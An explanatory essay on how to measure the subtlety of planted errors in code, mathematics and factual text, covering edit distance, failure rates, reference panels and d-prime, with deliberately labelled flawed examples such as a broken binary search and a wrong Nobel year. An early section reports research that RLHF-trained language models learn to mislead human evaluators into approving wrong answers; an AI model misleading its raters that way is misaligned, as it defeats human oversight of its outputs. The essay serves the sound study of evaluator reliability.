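# Measuring how subtle a planted error is, and comparing detection rates across code, mathematics and factual text

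## What a planted error is, and what it means to call one subtle

A planted error is a known mistake that a researcher puts into a text, proof or program that otherwise seems correct, to see whether checkers find it. The researcher records what changed and where, then gives the altered copy to the checkers without telling them what the change was. The detector, which does the checking, can be a single rater, a panel, a language model or a program that runs tests. The detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the number planted.

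Software engineers used the method in the 1970s under the names "bebugging" and "fault seeding". They added known bugs to a program, had a tester search it, and used the share of known bugs the tester missed to estimate how many real bugs remained. That inference holds only if the planted bugs are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Medical editors later gave peer reviewers the same test. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, three test papers that each contained nine major and five minor errors of method. In the first paper, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors on average, about 29%, and short training courses barely helped. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test on AI systems, with 100 errors spread over ten psychology papers. The best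 system caught 71 errors and the weakest caught 30.

An edit meant to plant an error can fail to create one. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of scientific papers into which two language models inserted errors, human annotators judged 53 of 59 insertions by one model and 57 of 59 by the other to be valid errors. Litvak only spot-checked his hundred edits, so a few of the "misses" in his count may be edits that introduced no error.

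### Why researchers test raters this way

Much of the recent interest in planted errors comes from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of model outputs. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer, and then use the reward model to train the language model. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes this process and cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figures for annotator agreement in their methods sections. If annotators miss an error, the flawed output earns a good score and training reinforces it.

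Raters do miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had a critic, a language model trained to write criticisms, review ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate round without criticisms, a second contractor lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time. Some of that gap may be because the critic picked out the weaker answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that raters had just stated, and the raters didn't notice 91% of the swaps.

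How much harm this does in training is less clear. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that after RLHF, human evaluators approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems. A critique on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer held enough information to settle the question. When the critics fixed one of the reading set-ups and retrained, accuracy rose to 72% and the misleading behaviour did not appear in the simulated results. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The size of the effect is therefore in doubt, but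 that incentive is still a reason to find out what raters miss.

Nobody has a full list of the errors that models make unprompted, so a study that relies on those errors can't count how many the raters miss. McAleese and colleagues give this as one reason for paying contractors to insert bugs. They explain that a rater may not notice what a criticism has left out, but can easily say whether it mentions a bug that someone has already described. Raters also agreed with one another more often when they had such a description. However, the inserted bugs differed a good deal from the ones that models produce on their own.

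### What a detection rate leaves open

Suppose a study finds that raters catch 70% of the errors planted in code and 50% of those planted in factual text. People may be better at checking code than facts, but the difference could also arise because the raters were different people, the errors in the text were harder to find, or the code raters had more time and better tools.

A gap in detection rates between code and text can come entirely from the choice of errors. Suppose raters are equally good at both, catching 80% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. If the code set has three easy errors for every hard one, and the text set has three hard errors for every easy one, raters will catch 70% of the errors in code and 50% in text.

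Real error sets vary at least this much. Litvak threw out his first batch because the errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. Only later versions, some made by deleting a necessary sentence, could distinguish one system from another. Over 60% of Schroter's reviewers who rejected the papers spotted the biased randomization, far above the average for major errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had falsified some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the false ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Planting more errors of one kind can raise or lower the overall detection rate, which was 44% in that study.

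Conditions also differ between domains, even within a single study. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to judge a program, and the programming evaluators could write test cases and run the code. The readers were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, while the programming evaluators were ten engineering and computer science students. Before any RLHF, the readers misjudged 41 to 43% of outputs and the programming evaluators misjudged 31%. These were the model's own errors, and the figures include sound outputs wrongly rejected, but such differences in conditions would also complicate a comparison of planted errors. Finding out whether flaws in code are easier to see would take a separate experiment.

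### Subtlety and severity

Subtlety is how hard an error is to find for a given detector with given tools and time, so it depends on more than the error itself. Write *p*(*e*, *d*, *u*, *t*) for the chance that detector *d*, with tools *u* and time *t*, catches error *e*. The lower that chance, the subtler the error is for that detector under those conditions. A detection rate averages many such chances, and the 70% and 50% rates may involve different errors, detectors, tools and times all at once.

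The tools belong in the definition because changing them can change how often the same errors are caught. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors looked for the first mistake in 107 flawed pieces of step-by-step reasoning. They missed 38% of these mistakes without the answer to the problem and 17% with it. Wu found a larger effect with language models as judges. They almost always noticed a swapped preference when they could still see their earlier reasoning, but missed more than half of the swaps once he removed it.

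Researchers have planted "subtle" errors with different detectors in mind. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked experts to write flawed science solutions that would deceive a non-expert, even one with a calculator and time to look up formulas online. McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to confirm that a language-model critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this rule. An error could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the second study, human reviewers could run the code and took a median of about fifty minutes per example, but they still caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the critics did. Some studies sort errors into subtle, clear and blatant, and these labels also need to specify who is looking for the error and what help they have.

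Severity is different from subtlety. It is the harm or wrongness that an error causes if nobody finds it. Suppose a medicine leaflet misspells "Dosage" in large type at the top. Nearly every reader notices, and the mistake hurts no one. Further down, a table gives the daily dose as 5 milligrams instead of 5 micrograms. The line looks ordinary to anyone who does not know the drug, but a patient who follows it takes a thousand times the right amount.

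McAleese and colleagues charted the severity of bugs separately from how hard they were for people to catch. On average, the bugs that contractors had inserted were both more severe and harder to catch than the bugs that raters had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. The two properties are easy to confuse because they can rise together in a particular collection. Schroter's "major" and "minor" are grades of severity, so we can't infer from the reviewers' poor score on major errors that those errors were well hidden.

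A study that records only an overall mark cannot show whether graders missed an error or noticed it and considered it minor. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test with one sound submission and seven copies, each containing one planted error. The sound version scored 95%. A copy whose paper claimed an adjustment that was missing from the model scored 90%, and a copy that claimed a causal effect based only on an association scored 93%. Only the copy with invented data lost many marks. Either explanation could account for the smaller effect of the other errors.

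### Flagging, locating and explaining

A detector can catch an error by flagging it (saying that something is wrong with the item), locating it (pointing to the faulty place) or explaining it (saying what is wrong there). For example, a pharmacist flags the error by calling the leaflet unreliable, locates it by pointing to the line with the dose, and explains it by saying that the unit should be micrograms.

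Counting any flag as a success is the most generous rule, because a detector can flag a flawed item for a bad reason. A detector that flags everything will catch every error, but it will also raise false alarms by flagging sound items. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, monitors working without the answer flagged some step in 62% of the flawed solutions but named the correct step in only 26%. When given the answer, they flagged a step in over 80% and named the correct one in 38%. Flags placed after the true first error rose from 21% to 35% and accounted for much of the apparent improvement. A study that used the generous rule would have reported a much larger gain in detection.

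Explanations of an error are harder to score. In one of the programming tasks that Recchia and colleagues assembled, human experts judged arguments about whether a program worked. They recognised 92% of the flawed arguments as flawed, but their account of the flaw matched the reference explanation in only 60% of cases. Some of that gap may come from the matching, since two competent people can describe the same flaw in different words. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids this problem by having participants point to the planted error and then choose its type from five options, only two of which occur in the material. Their answers are easy to score, but choosing "incorrect calculation" from a list is less demanding than giving the correct figure.

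A detection rate therefore needs to be reported with its rule, detector, tools and time, because 60% in one study may mean something quite different from 60% in another.

### Three errors to measure

Three small errors, one from each domain, will serve as test cases for every measure of subtlety.

The code example is a binary search, a standard way of finding a value in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. The variables `low` and `high` mark the ends of the stretch still under search. The sound version reads:

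```
low = 0
high = len(items) - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) // 2
    if items[mid] == target:
        return mid
    if items[mid] < target:
        low = mid + 1
    else:
        high = mid - 1
return None
```

The planted error changes the third line to `while low < high:`. When `low` and `high` are equal, the altered loop stops with one item unchecked. If that item is the target, the program wrongly reports that the list does not contain it. For example, when searching for 3 in the list 3, 8, 12, the program checks 8, discards it and everything above it, and stops before checking 3.

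The mathematical example is the true statement that, for any whole number *n*, if 12 divides *n*², then 6 divides *n*. If 12 divides *n*², then so do the primes 2 and 3. A prime that divides a square also divides the number squared, so 2 and 3 both divide *n*, and hence 6 does. The planted error replaces the 6 with 12, giving "if 12 divides *n*², then 12 divides *n*". This is false for *n* = 6, since 12 divides 36 but not 6.

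In the factual example, the planted error changes the year Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry from 1911 to 1910. Nothing else in the sentence changes, and the sentence alone gives a reader no reason to doubt the year.

Researchers could measure how subtle a planted error is in at least five ways. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the correct version into the flawed one. Panel share is the fraction of a fixed group of detectors, separate from the raters under test, that catches the error. Time to detect is the working time an expert needs to catch the error after first seeing the material. Refutation length is the smallest number of inference steps and lookups needed to show that it is an error. Verifier resources are the compute, money or number of runs that a fixed automated checker needs for a specified chance of catching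 the error.

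## The size of the change: edit distance and its variants

Anyone with both the correct and flawed versions of a text can compute the edit distance between them, usually by counting single-character changes. Programmers also call it Levenshtein distance, after the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein, who described it in 1965.

The computation starts with the shortest beginnings of the two texts and works up to the whole. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the sound version and the first *j* characters of the flawed one. Then:

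```
D(i, 0) = i
D(0, j) = j
D(i, j) = the smallest of
            D(i-1, j) + 1          (delete a character)
            D(i, j-1) + 1          (insert a character)
            D(i-1, j-1) + c(i, j)  (keep or substitute)
```

Here *c*(*i*, *j*) is 0 if the two characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The first two lines cover the cases where one beginning is empty, so the only option is to delete or insert everything. For texts of *m* and *n* characters, the edit distance is *D*(*m*, *n*).

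In the mathematical example, the planted error only changes "6" to "12". Turning "6" into "1" takes one substitution, so *D*(1, 1) = 1. Inserting the "2" takes one more edit, and no shorter sequence of edits works, so *D*(1, 2) = 2. The distance is 1 for the code, where `<=` loses one character to become `<`, and 1 for the fact, where one digit of Curie's year changes.

These numbers barely differ between the errors, and the one difference comes only from notation. If the planted statement said that 9 divides *n*, the edit distance would be a single character, and *n* = 6 would still be a counterexample. Some researchers divide the distance by the length of the text. This accounts for a reader having more to search in a long text, but here it would mostly measure how much correct material the researcher had put around the error.

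### Tokens, trees and embeddings

One variant counts tokens instead of characters. A token is a unit such as a word, a number or an operator. Since "6", "12", "1911" and `<=` are each one token, all three errors have a distance of 1. The count no longer depends on how many digits a number has, but it also no longer distinguishes the errors. Language models often split long numbers into several tokens, so the distance can depend on which model's tokens the researcher counts.

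For programs, researchers can also compare syntax trees. A syntax tree represents the grammatical structure of the code, so a loop has branches for its condition and its body. The distance is the number of nodes that someone would have to add, remove or relabel to turn one tree into the other. This ignores spacing and comments, which have no effect on what the program does. The binary search error relabels one node. A linguist could draw a tree for the sentence about Curie too, but there is no reason to think that a one-node change is the same size in an English sentence as in a program.

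A third variant is meant to measure the change in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual distance between two vectors *u* and *v* is 1 − (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is 0 when they point in the same direction. In principle, this could detect a small edit that reverses a claim, such as an added "not". However, a sentence that dates Curie's prize to 1910 is about the same person, prize and period as the correct sentence, so the distance between the two will probably be small. A true paraphrase could easily be further from the correct sentence. The distance also depends on the embedding model, so two groups can get different values for the same error.

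### When the planted error is a number

The size of a numerical error can also be measured by the gap between the wrong and right values. Curie's year is off by 1, and 12 is twice 6. In the medicine leaflet, changing "micrograms" to "milligrams" takes only three substitutions but multiplies the dose by a thousand. The binary search error has no numerical gap, so this measure doesn't apply to it.

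Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, compared edit distance with the numerical gap between wrong and correct answers. They gave five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 wrong results from a broken calculator mixed with 300 correct ones, and asked the models to accept or reject each one. The wrong results had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models rejected more of them as the edit distance grew, but rejection did not follow the numerical gap in the same way. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.49. For example, changing 123 to −123 takes one edit and shifts the value by 246, while changing it to 119 takes two edits and shifts the value by 4.

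Even in this narrow task, errors with the same edit distance were not equally easy to detect. A flipped sign changes only one character, but GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 detected it more often than any other kind of error. Most of the models detected a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere. They also detected more errors in calculations they could do unaided, and rejected far fewer wrong results when the correct answer was above a million. All five models are long out of date, so the rates themselves matter little now.

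*EduPanel* planted false scores on a five-point scale and had human experts rate their agreement with each score. Changing a 5 to a 3 or to a 1 replaces one character either way, so edit distance would treat the two errors alike. But the experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. By the same rule, the experts wrongly rejected 10% of the sound scores.

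This is some evidence that size predicts detection when the errors are all of one type, but it is limited because the study had only 26 planted scores across the three gap sizes. A four-point gap is possible only between 1 and 5, so the widest gaps always involved the most extreme scores, which experts may notice regardless of the gap. Direction may also matter, since the experts caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low.

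Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built a scale of this kind. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers, with three levels for each type of error. For numerical errors, the lowest level was a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body of the paper. The middle level included swapped digits, and the highest included percentages that added up to more than 100. Averaged across error types, almost all of the twelve AI reviewers caught more errors as the level rose.

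The levels don't measure size alone. A set of percentages that adds up to 101 may be one digit away from the truth, but a reader can see the error without looking anywhere else. Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that they calibrated the levels within each type of error, not across types, so a "subtle" numerical error and a "subtle" citation error may not be equally hard to find.

### The syntactic and semantic size of a fault

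In programs, the size of a fault can also be measured by its effect on the results. *A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) defines a fault's syntactic size as the fewest statements or tokens that must change to correct the program. Its semantic size is the share of possible inputs for which the program gives a wrong result, also known as the fault's failure rate.

Let *S*(*x*) be the correct output for an input *x*, and *P*(*x*) the output of the faulty program. If all the inputs in a set *D* are equally likely, then:

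```
failure rate = (number of inputs x in D where P(x) differs from S(x))
               / (number of inputs in D)
```

If users supply some inputs more often than others, each input should count in proportion to its frequency.

The binary search shows how much the two sizes can differ. In a list of seven different items at positions 0 to 6, the program first checks position 3. If the target is lower, it checks position 1. If the target isn't there either, one candidate remains, at position 0 or 2, but `low` and `high` are now equal, so the altered loop stops without checking it. The same happens on the other side with positions 4 and 6. The program finds the items at positions 1, 3 and 5 but misses the other four, so a one-character edit produces a failure rate of 4/7, or about 57%.

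Other one-character edits to the same program give very different failure rates:

| Edit | Items missed in a list of 7 | Items missed in a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| `len(items) - 1` becomes `len(items) - 2` | 1 | 1 |
| `low <= high` becomes `low < high` | 4 | 489 |
| `==` becomes `!=` | 7 | 1,000 |

These figures count only searches for items in the list. The running example still gives the right answer when the target is absent. If half of all searches are for absent items, its failure rate in the list of seven falls from 4/7 to 2/7. A failure rate therefore means little unless the researcher also states the set of inputs it was measured on.

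In one example from Offutt and Hayes, a loop subtracts 1 from every element of an array when it should add 1. The fault is a single operator, but it makes every result wrong. In another, a program computes the mean instead of the median. Much of the code is different, but the answers agree for many lists. Their example of a fault that is small in both senses is a `>=` that should have been `>`. The binary search error is a similar slip, but it makes roughly half of the searches for listed items fail.

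Most programs have too many inputs to test them all, so researchers usually have to estimate the failure rate. Offutt and Hayes suggest counting how many test cases catch the fault, using the study's own tests, random tests or inputs that reflect normal use. They report results for 55 faults planted by hand in C++ programs. At least 80% of the test cases caught each of the 15 easiest faults, between 20% and 52% caught each of the next 14, and at most 10% caught each of the remaining 26. They considered the 15 easiest faults nearly useless for an experiment, but admit this is a matter of intuition.

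Strecker and Memon, in *Faults' Context Matters*, object to both syntactic and semantic size. They show a short program in which the same change of operator occurs twice. In one place the program never reaches the faulty line, and in the other it fails every time, so a tester can't predict from the text of the edit whether the program will fail. They also object that the definition of semantic size doesn't specify how many inputs to sample, and that a fault with a low failure rate may not be hard to find if the tester uses a better method than trying random inputs.

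Their other example is a program that asks for a number between 1 and 100 and launches missiles if the user types 4058295011. Its failure rate is close to zero and its severity is enormous. Random tests would almost certainly miss the fault, but a person reading the code would probably notice the call to `launchMissiles` immediately. The failure rate describes how hard a fault is to find by running the program on sampled inputs, and the faults that are hard to find by reading the code may be quite different.

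### Failure rates for proofs and facts

A false general statement in mathematics has something like a failure rate, because it holds in some cases and fails in others. The planted statement "if 12 divides *n*², then 12 divides *n*" fails for 6, 18, 30 and every twelfth number after that, so 1 in 12 whole numbers is a counterexample. But the statement applies only to numbers whose square is divisible by 12, which are the multiples of 6, and it fails for half of those. Either rate is reasonable, depending on the checker. A person who tries whole numbers at random has a 1/12 chance of finding a counterexample on each try, while one who tries only numbers that meet the condition has a 1/2 chance.

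A proof can also be wrong when its conclusion is true. Someone might argue that 12 divides *n*², so 12 divides *n*, so 6 divides *n*. The conclusion is true whenever 12 divides *n*², so its failure rate is zero, even though the middle step is false. A researcher would therefore have to compute a failure rate for each step. Many steps make a claim about a single object, such as the value of one integral, so their failure rate can only be 0 or 1.

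The sentence about Curie has the same problem, because it has no inputs and is simply false. One could list the questions it answers (who won, which prize, in what year) and count the wrong answers, which gives one in three. But adding the country to the sentence and "in which country?" to the list would lower the rate to one in four without making the wrong year any harder to spot. One could also count how many of the sources a reader might consult contradict the claim. That would give some indication of how likely a reader is to catch the error, but it depends on the reader's library and search habits as much as on the error.

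### What tests reveal about planted faults

Software researchers have often tried to plant faults that look like real ones, assuming that faults with similar text will behave alike. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, tested this assumption on 592 real faults from 15 Java projects and about 2.6 million artificial ones from four fault-seeding tools. They measured textual similarity with BLEU, a machine-translation metric based on the short runs of tokens that two texts share. They measured behavioural similarity by comparing the sets of tests that catch each fault, *A* and *B*. The score is the number of tests in both sets divided by √(|*A*| × |*B*|), which is 1 when exactly the same tests catch both faults and 0 when no test catches both.

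How closely an artificial fault's text resembled a real fault made almost no difference to how similarly it behaved. The artificial faults closest in text to a real fault had an average behavioural similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the most distant and 0.41 for a random selection. Even among the artificial faults that behaved most like real ones, the correlation between textual and behavioural similarity was below 0.1.

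This study compared planted faults with real faults, not with the sound program, so it doesn't directly show whether larger edits are easier to catch, though two of its other results come closer. Ojdanic and colleagues found that pairs of faults planted at the same place in a program were nearly identical as text but often differed widely in how closely they behaved like the real fault. They also found that one of the tools, DeepMutation, tended to replace too much code at once, and its faults were caught by ten more tests on average than the other tools' faults. Very large edits may well be easy to catch, but small ones can be either easy or hard.

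The share of tests that catch a fault can also show whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared 38 real faults in Space, a program developed at the European Space Agency, with 132 faults that people had planted by hand in seven smaller programs, trying to make them realistic. On average, 14% of the test cases caught a real fault, but only 3.5% caught a planted one.

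The real and planted faults came from different programs, so Space might have had better tests. To check this, Andrews and colleagues made thousands of mechanical edits to all eight programs, such as swapping an operator or deleting a statement. Individual tests generally caught fewer of these edits in Space than in the smaller programs, so stronger tests are an unlikely explanation. In Space, random sets of 100 tests caught 75% of the mechanical edits and 77% of the real faults. In the smaller programs, they caught 6 to 34 percentage points more of the mechanical edits than of the hand-planted faults.

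Much of the difficulty of detecting the hand-planted faults probably came from selection. The team that first assembled them had discarded about 38% of the candidates because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. Judging a testing method by the remaining faults would underestimate how well it finds real ones, if Space is typical. That is uncertain because Space was the only program in the study with real faults. The length of each edit would not have revealed the selection, which was based on how many tests caught each fault.

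### Deleted text and the reader's knowledge

Edit distance is most misleading when the planted error is an omission. Deleting a 120-character sentence takes 120 edits, so it counts as 120 times as large as the one-character error in Curie's year, but this larger distance doesn't make the missing sentence obvious.

Litvak found nearly the opposite with his psychology papers, where he had to delete text to make the errors hard enough to find. In one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the meta-analysis required, and in another the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. All the systems together caught 93 of his 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, which leave no false sentence to point to. One of them removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Many published papers lack such statements,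 so a reviewer may not treat their absence as an error.

Large deletions also had surprisingly little effect on language models' judgments in *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026). Mittal and Arike took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, deleted some steps from the middle, and asked three models to score the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average score was still about 3. The deleted steps were chosen at random, so some may have been unnecessary. But the scores were also too high compared with those of a model that had seen the original solution and the missing steps.

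In a separate test, Mittal and Arike replaced one step with an illogical rewrite and asked the three models whether it followed from the steps before it. The models caught between 83% and 95% of these errors. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% depending on the kind of edit, but it did not correlate with how similar the rewrite looked to the original. Many of the rewrites closest to the original text changed a number or an operator that the argument depended on.

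Edit distance is still useful because it takes very little computation, and two groups that plant the same error will get the same value. A study can report it to show that the errors in one set are not just longer than those in another. Within a single type of error, such as wrong digits in a calculation, it may also give a rough idea of which errors detectors will catch. The evidence does not support using it to match an error in code with one in a factual text.

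Edit distance leaves out what the reader knows. Changing the year of Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry from 1911 to 1910 takes one edit, and so does changing it to 1711. A reader who knows only that she worked around 1900 will reject 1711 and probably accept 1910. Changing it to 1903 is a larger error than 1910 both in edits (two) and in years (eight), but a reader who half remembers that Curie won the Physics prize in 1903 may find it the most convincing of the three. A historian of the prizes would immediately spot all three errors.

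## The share of a panel that catches the error

A researcher can account for the reader's knowledge by giving a panel of people the material containing the error and counting how many of them catch it. If 12 of 20 programmers catch the binary search error, its panel share is 60%. The same procedure works for code, mathematics and factual text. The lower the share, the subtler the error is for people like those on the panel.

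### Running a reference panel

The researcher first recruits a panel by a stated rule, such as "professional programmers with at least two years of Python". Every panelist gets the same instructions, time limit and tools.

The researcher then mixes flawed items with sound ones, since a panel that sees only flawed items soon learns to flag everything. Nobody should see both versions of an item, because the difference between them would reveal the error. The researcher can recruit 40 people and split them at random for each item, so that twenty see the binary search with `<=` and the other twenty see it with `<`. The first group shows how often people object to the correct program.

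The researcher has to define what counts as a catch before anyone looks at the answers. For the binary search, a panel member might have to point to the loop condition or give a list on which the program fails. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version each person saw. The researcher then reports the share of the panel that caught the error and the share that flagged the sound version.

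### How precise the share is

Twenty people are a small sample, and another twenty from the same population would probably give a different share. A 95% Wilson interval shows how far the true share could plausibly be from the observed one. If *p* is the observed share and *n* is the number of people, then:

```
centre     = (p + k²/2n) / (1 + k²/n)
half-width = k · √( p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n² ) / (1 + k²/n)      with k = 1.96
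```

For 12 catches by 20 people, the centre is 0.584 and the half-width is 0.197, so the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. An error that only 8 of the 20 caught would have an interval from 22% to 61%. These intervals overlap so much that the researcher couldn't be confident which error is subtler. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many people. With 60 catches by 100 people, the interval is 50% to 69%, and with 240 catches by 400 people, it is 55% to 65%.

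The more familiar formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a similar interval for 12 out of 20 but fails when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If all 20 people catch an error, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

These intervals only allow for chance in who was on the panel. A study's overall detection rate also depends on which errors the researcher planted, and there are usually far fewer errors than people. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 undergraduates to inspect a spreadsheet seeded with eight errors. Working alone, they caught 63% of them. That rate comes from 480 chances to catch an error but only eight different errors, so another set of eight might have produced quite a different figure.

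*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) cites eight laboratory experiments in which 982 participants found 63% of all seeded errors, the same share as in Panko's experiment. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives an average of 60% for nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. Results vary between experiments, and *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) puts the usual range for people working alone at 50% to 80%.

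The range can be wider still within one experiment. Panko describes a 2004 study in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Three of the errors were each caught by fewer than 10% of the developers, and half were each caught by fewer than 40%. More than 40% of the developers missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. An average over such a set is a poor guide to any one error, so the panel share has to be calculated separately for each.

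### False alarms and d-prime

A panel can raise its detection rate just by flagging more items. Suppose one panel catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound items, while another catches 70% and wrongly flags 30%. The second panel may have the higher detection rate only because it flags items more readily.

A statistic called d-prime, written d′, combines the two rates:

```
d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

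first panel:   z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5
second panel:  z(0.70) − z(0.30) = 0.52 + 0.52 ≈ 1.0
```

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A panel that flags items at random flags flawed and sound items at the same rate, so its d′ is 0. By this measure, the second panel is worse at telling flawed items from sound ones, despite its higher detection rate.

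The formula comes from signal detection theory, which uses a simple model of how people decide. Each item gives the detector some impression that something is wrong, and the detector flags the item if that impression is stronger than a threshold called the criterion. The strength of the impressions from correct items follows a normal distribution, and the strength of those from flawed items follows another with the same spread and a higher mean. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is d′. Moving the criterion changes how often the detector flags each kind of item but doesn't change d′, so a cautious panel and a suspicious one can have the same d′.

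Equal spread is a doubtful assumption for planted errors, because a set that mixes obvious and subtle errors will probably produce more varied impressions than a set of sound items. Suppose the impressions from sound items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those from flawed items have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the panel flags 10% of the sound items, it catches 56% of the errors and d′ is 1.4. If the same panel relaxes its criterion and flags 30% of the sound items, it catches 74% of the errors and d′ falls to 1.2, although its ability hasn't changed.

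The formula also assumes that the criterion stays the same from item to item. Combining people with different criteria into a single pair of rates usually makes d′ too low, so it is better to calculate d′ for each person if everyone has judged enough items. A smaller problem arises when a panel flags no sound items, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate.

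When one panel judges every error against the same sound items, d′ ranks the errors in the same order as the share of the panel that catches them, because subtracting the same false alarm rate moves every value by the same amount. d′ matters when the researcher compares panels, such as programmers who flag 10% of sound programs and readers who flag 30% of sound paragraphs. The two panels need comparable items, because the false alarm rate depends on what counts as one item. Someone who wrongly flags one cell in a sound spreadsheet of 200 cells has a false alarm rate of 0.5% per cell, or 100% per spreadsheet.

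### Why the raters under test can't grade the errors

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether raters are better at checking code or factual text. To make the comparison fair, the researcher matches each code error that 60% of the code raters caught with a text error that 60% of the text raters caught. This matching guarantees a detection rate of 60% in both domains, however good or bad either group of raters is.

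Even within one domain, if a researcher grades errors by how many of the tested raters caught them, chance differences will look like differences in difficulty. If ten raters each have a 50% chance of catching each of 100 errors, about 17 errors will be caught by three or fewer raters and about 17 by seven or more, by chance. Labeling the first group "subtle" and the second "obvious" will make the raters seem far better at catching obvious errors. A new set of raters with the same 50% chance would catch about half of each group.

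The reference panel has to be separate from the raters under test. If only one pool of people is available, the researcher can split it at random and use one half to grade the errors and the other half for the test. Even then, an error that 60% of the panel catches in code may not be as subtle as one that 60% catches in text, because the code graders may be more skilled at their task than the text graders.

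Radiologists have used a graded set like this for years. A database from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology contains 154 chest X-rays that each show one lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer. The nodules are graded on a five-level scale from "extremely subtle" to "obvious". They occurred naturally, but researchers know where each one is and can count how many radiologists find it.

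Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026), in *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, showed 148 of these X-rays to 26 new readers. Nine had no training, 11 were radiology residents and six were attending radiologists, who have finished their training. The readers pressed a button while looking at where they thought the nodule was, and this counted as a catch if their gaze fell within a circle around the actual nodule. The circle covered about 1.3% of the image, so random guesses would rarely succeed, though guesses confined to the lungs would do somewhat better.

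The readers scanned more of the image when the nodule had a subtler grade, which suggests that the grades also apply to people who had no part in setting them. The most accurate readers did better than the others at every grade, but much of that result was inevitable because Alexander and colleagues had grouped the readers by their accuracy on those same 148 images. They report comparable results when they grouped the readers by professional rank, which avoids this problem.

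Published accounts differ on where the grades came from. Alexander and colleagues attribute them to a consensus among a panel of radiologists, while *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* attributes them to the performance of 20 radiologists. Grades that record opinions about difficulty need checking against what readers find. If the grades record performance instead, they are already close to the share of a panel that catches each lesion, and a fair check needs readers other than the original 20.

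Every X-ray that Alexander and colleagues used contained a nodule, and they told readers to guess if they couldn't find it, so their experiment has no false alarm rate. The database also includes X-rays without nodules. In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, participants saw both kinds and had to say whether a marked spot was a nodule, which makes it possible to count false alarms.

### Choosing people with the right knowledge

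The share of a panel that catches an error is most informative when some members catch it and others miss it. Historians of science would probably catch every wrong year for Curie's prize, and young children would probably catch none, so we couldn't use either panel to tell which wrong year is hardest to spot.

Different panels may also rank the same errors differently, since 1903 is convincing mainly to people who half remember Curie's Physics prize. A researcher who wants to know what a language model's annotators will miss should therefore have the errors graded by people whose knowledge is similar to theirs, even if experts would give more reliable answers.

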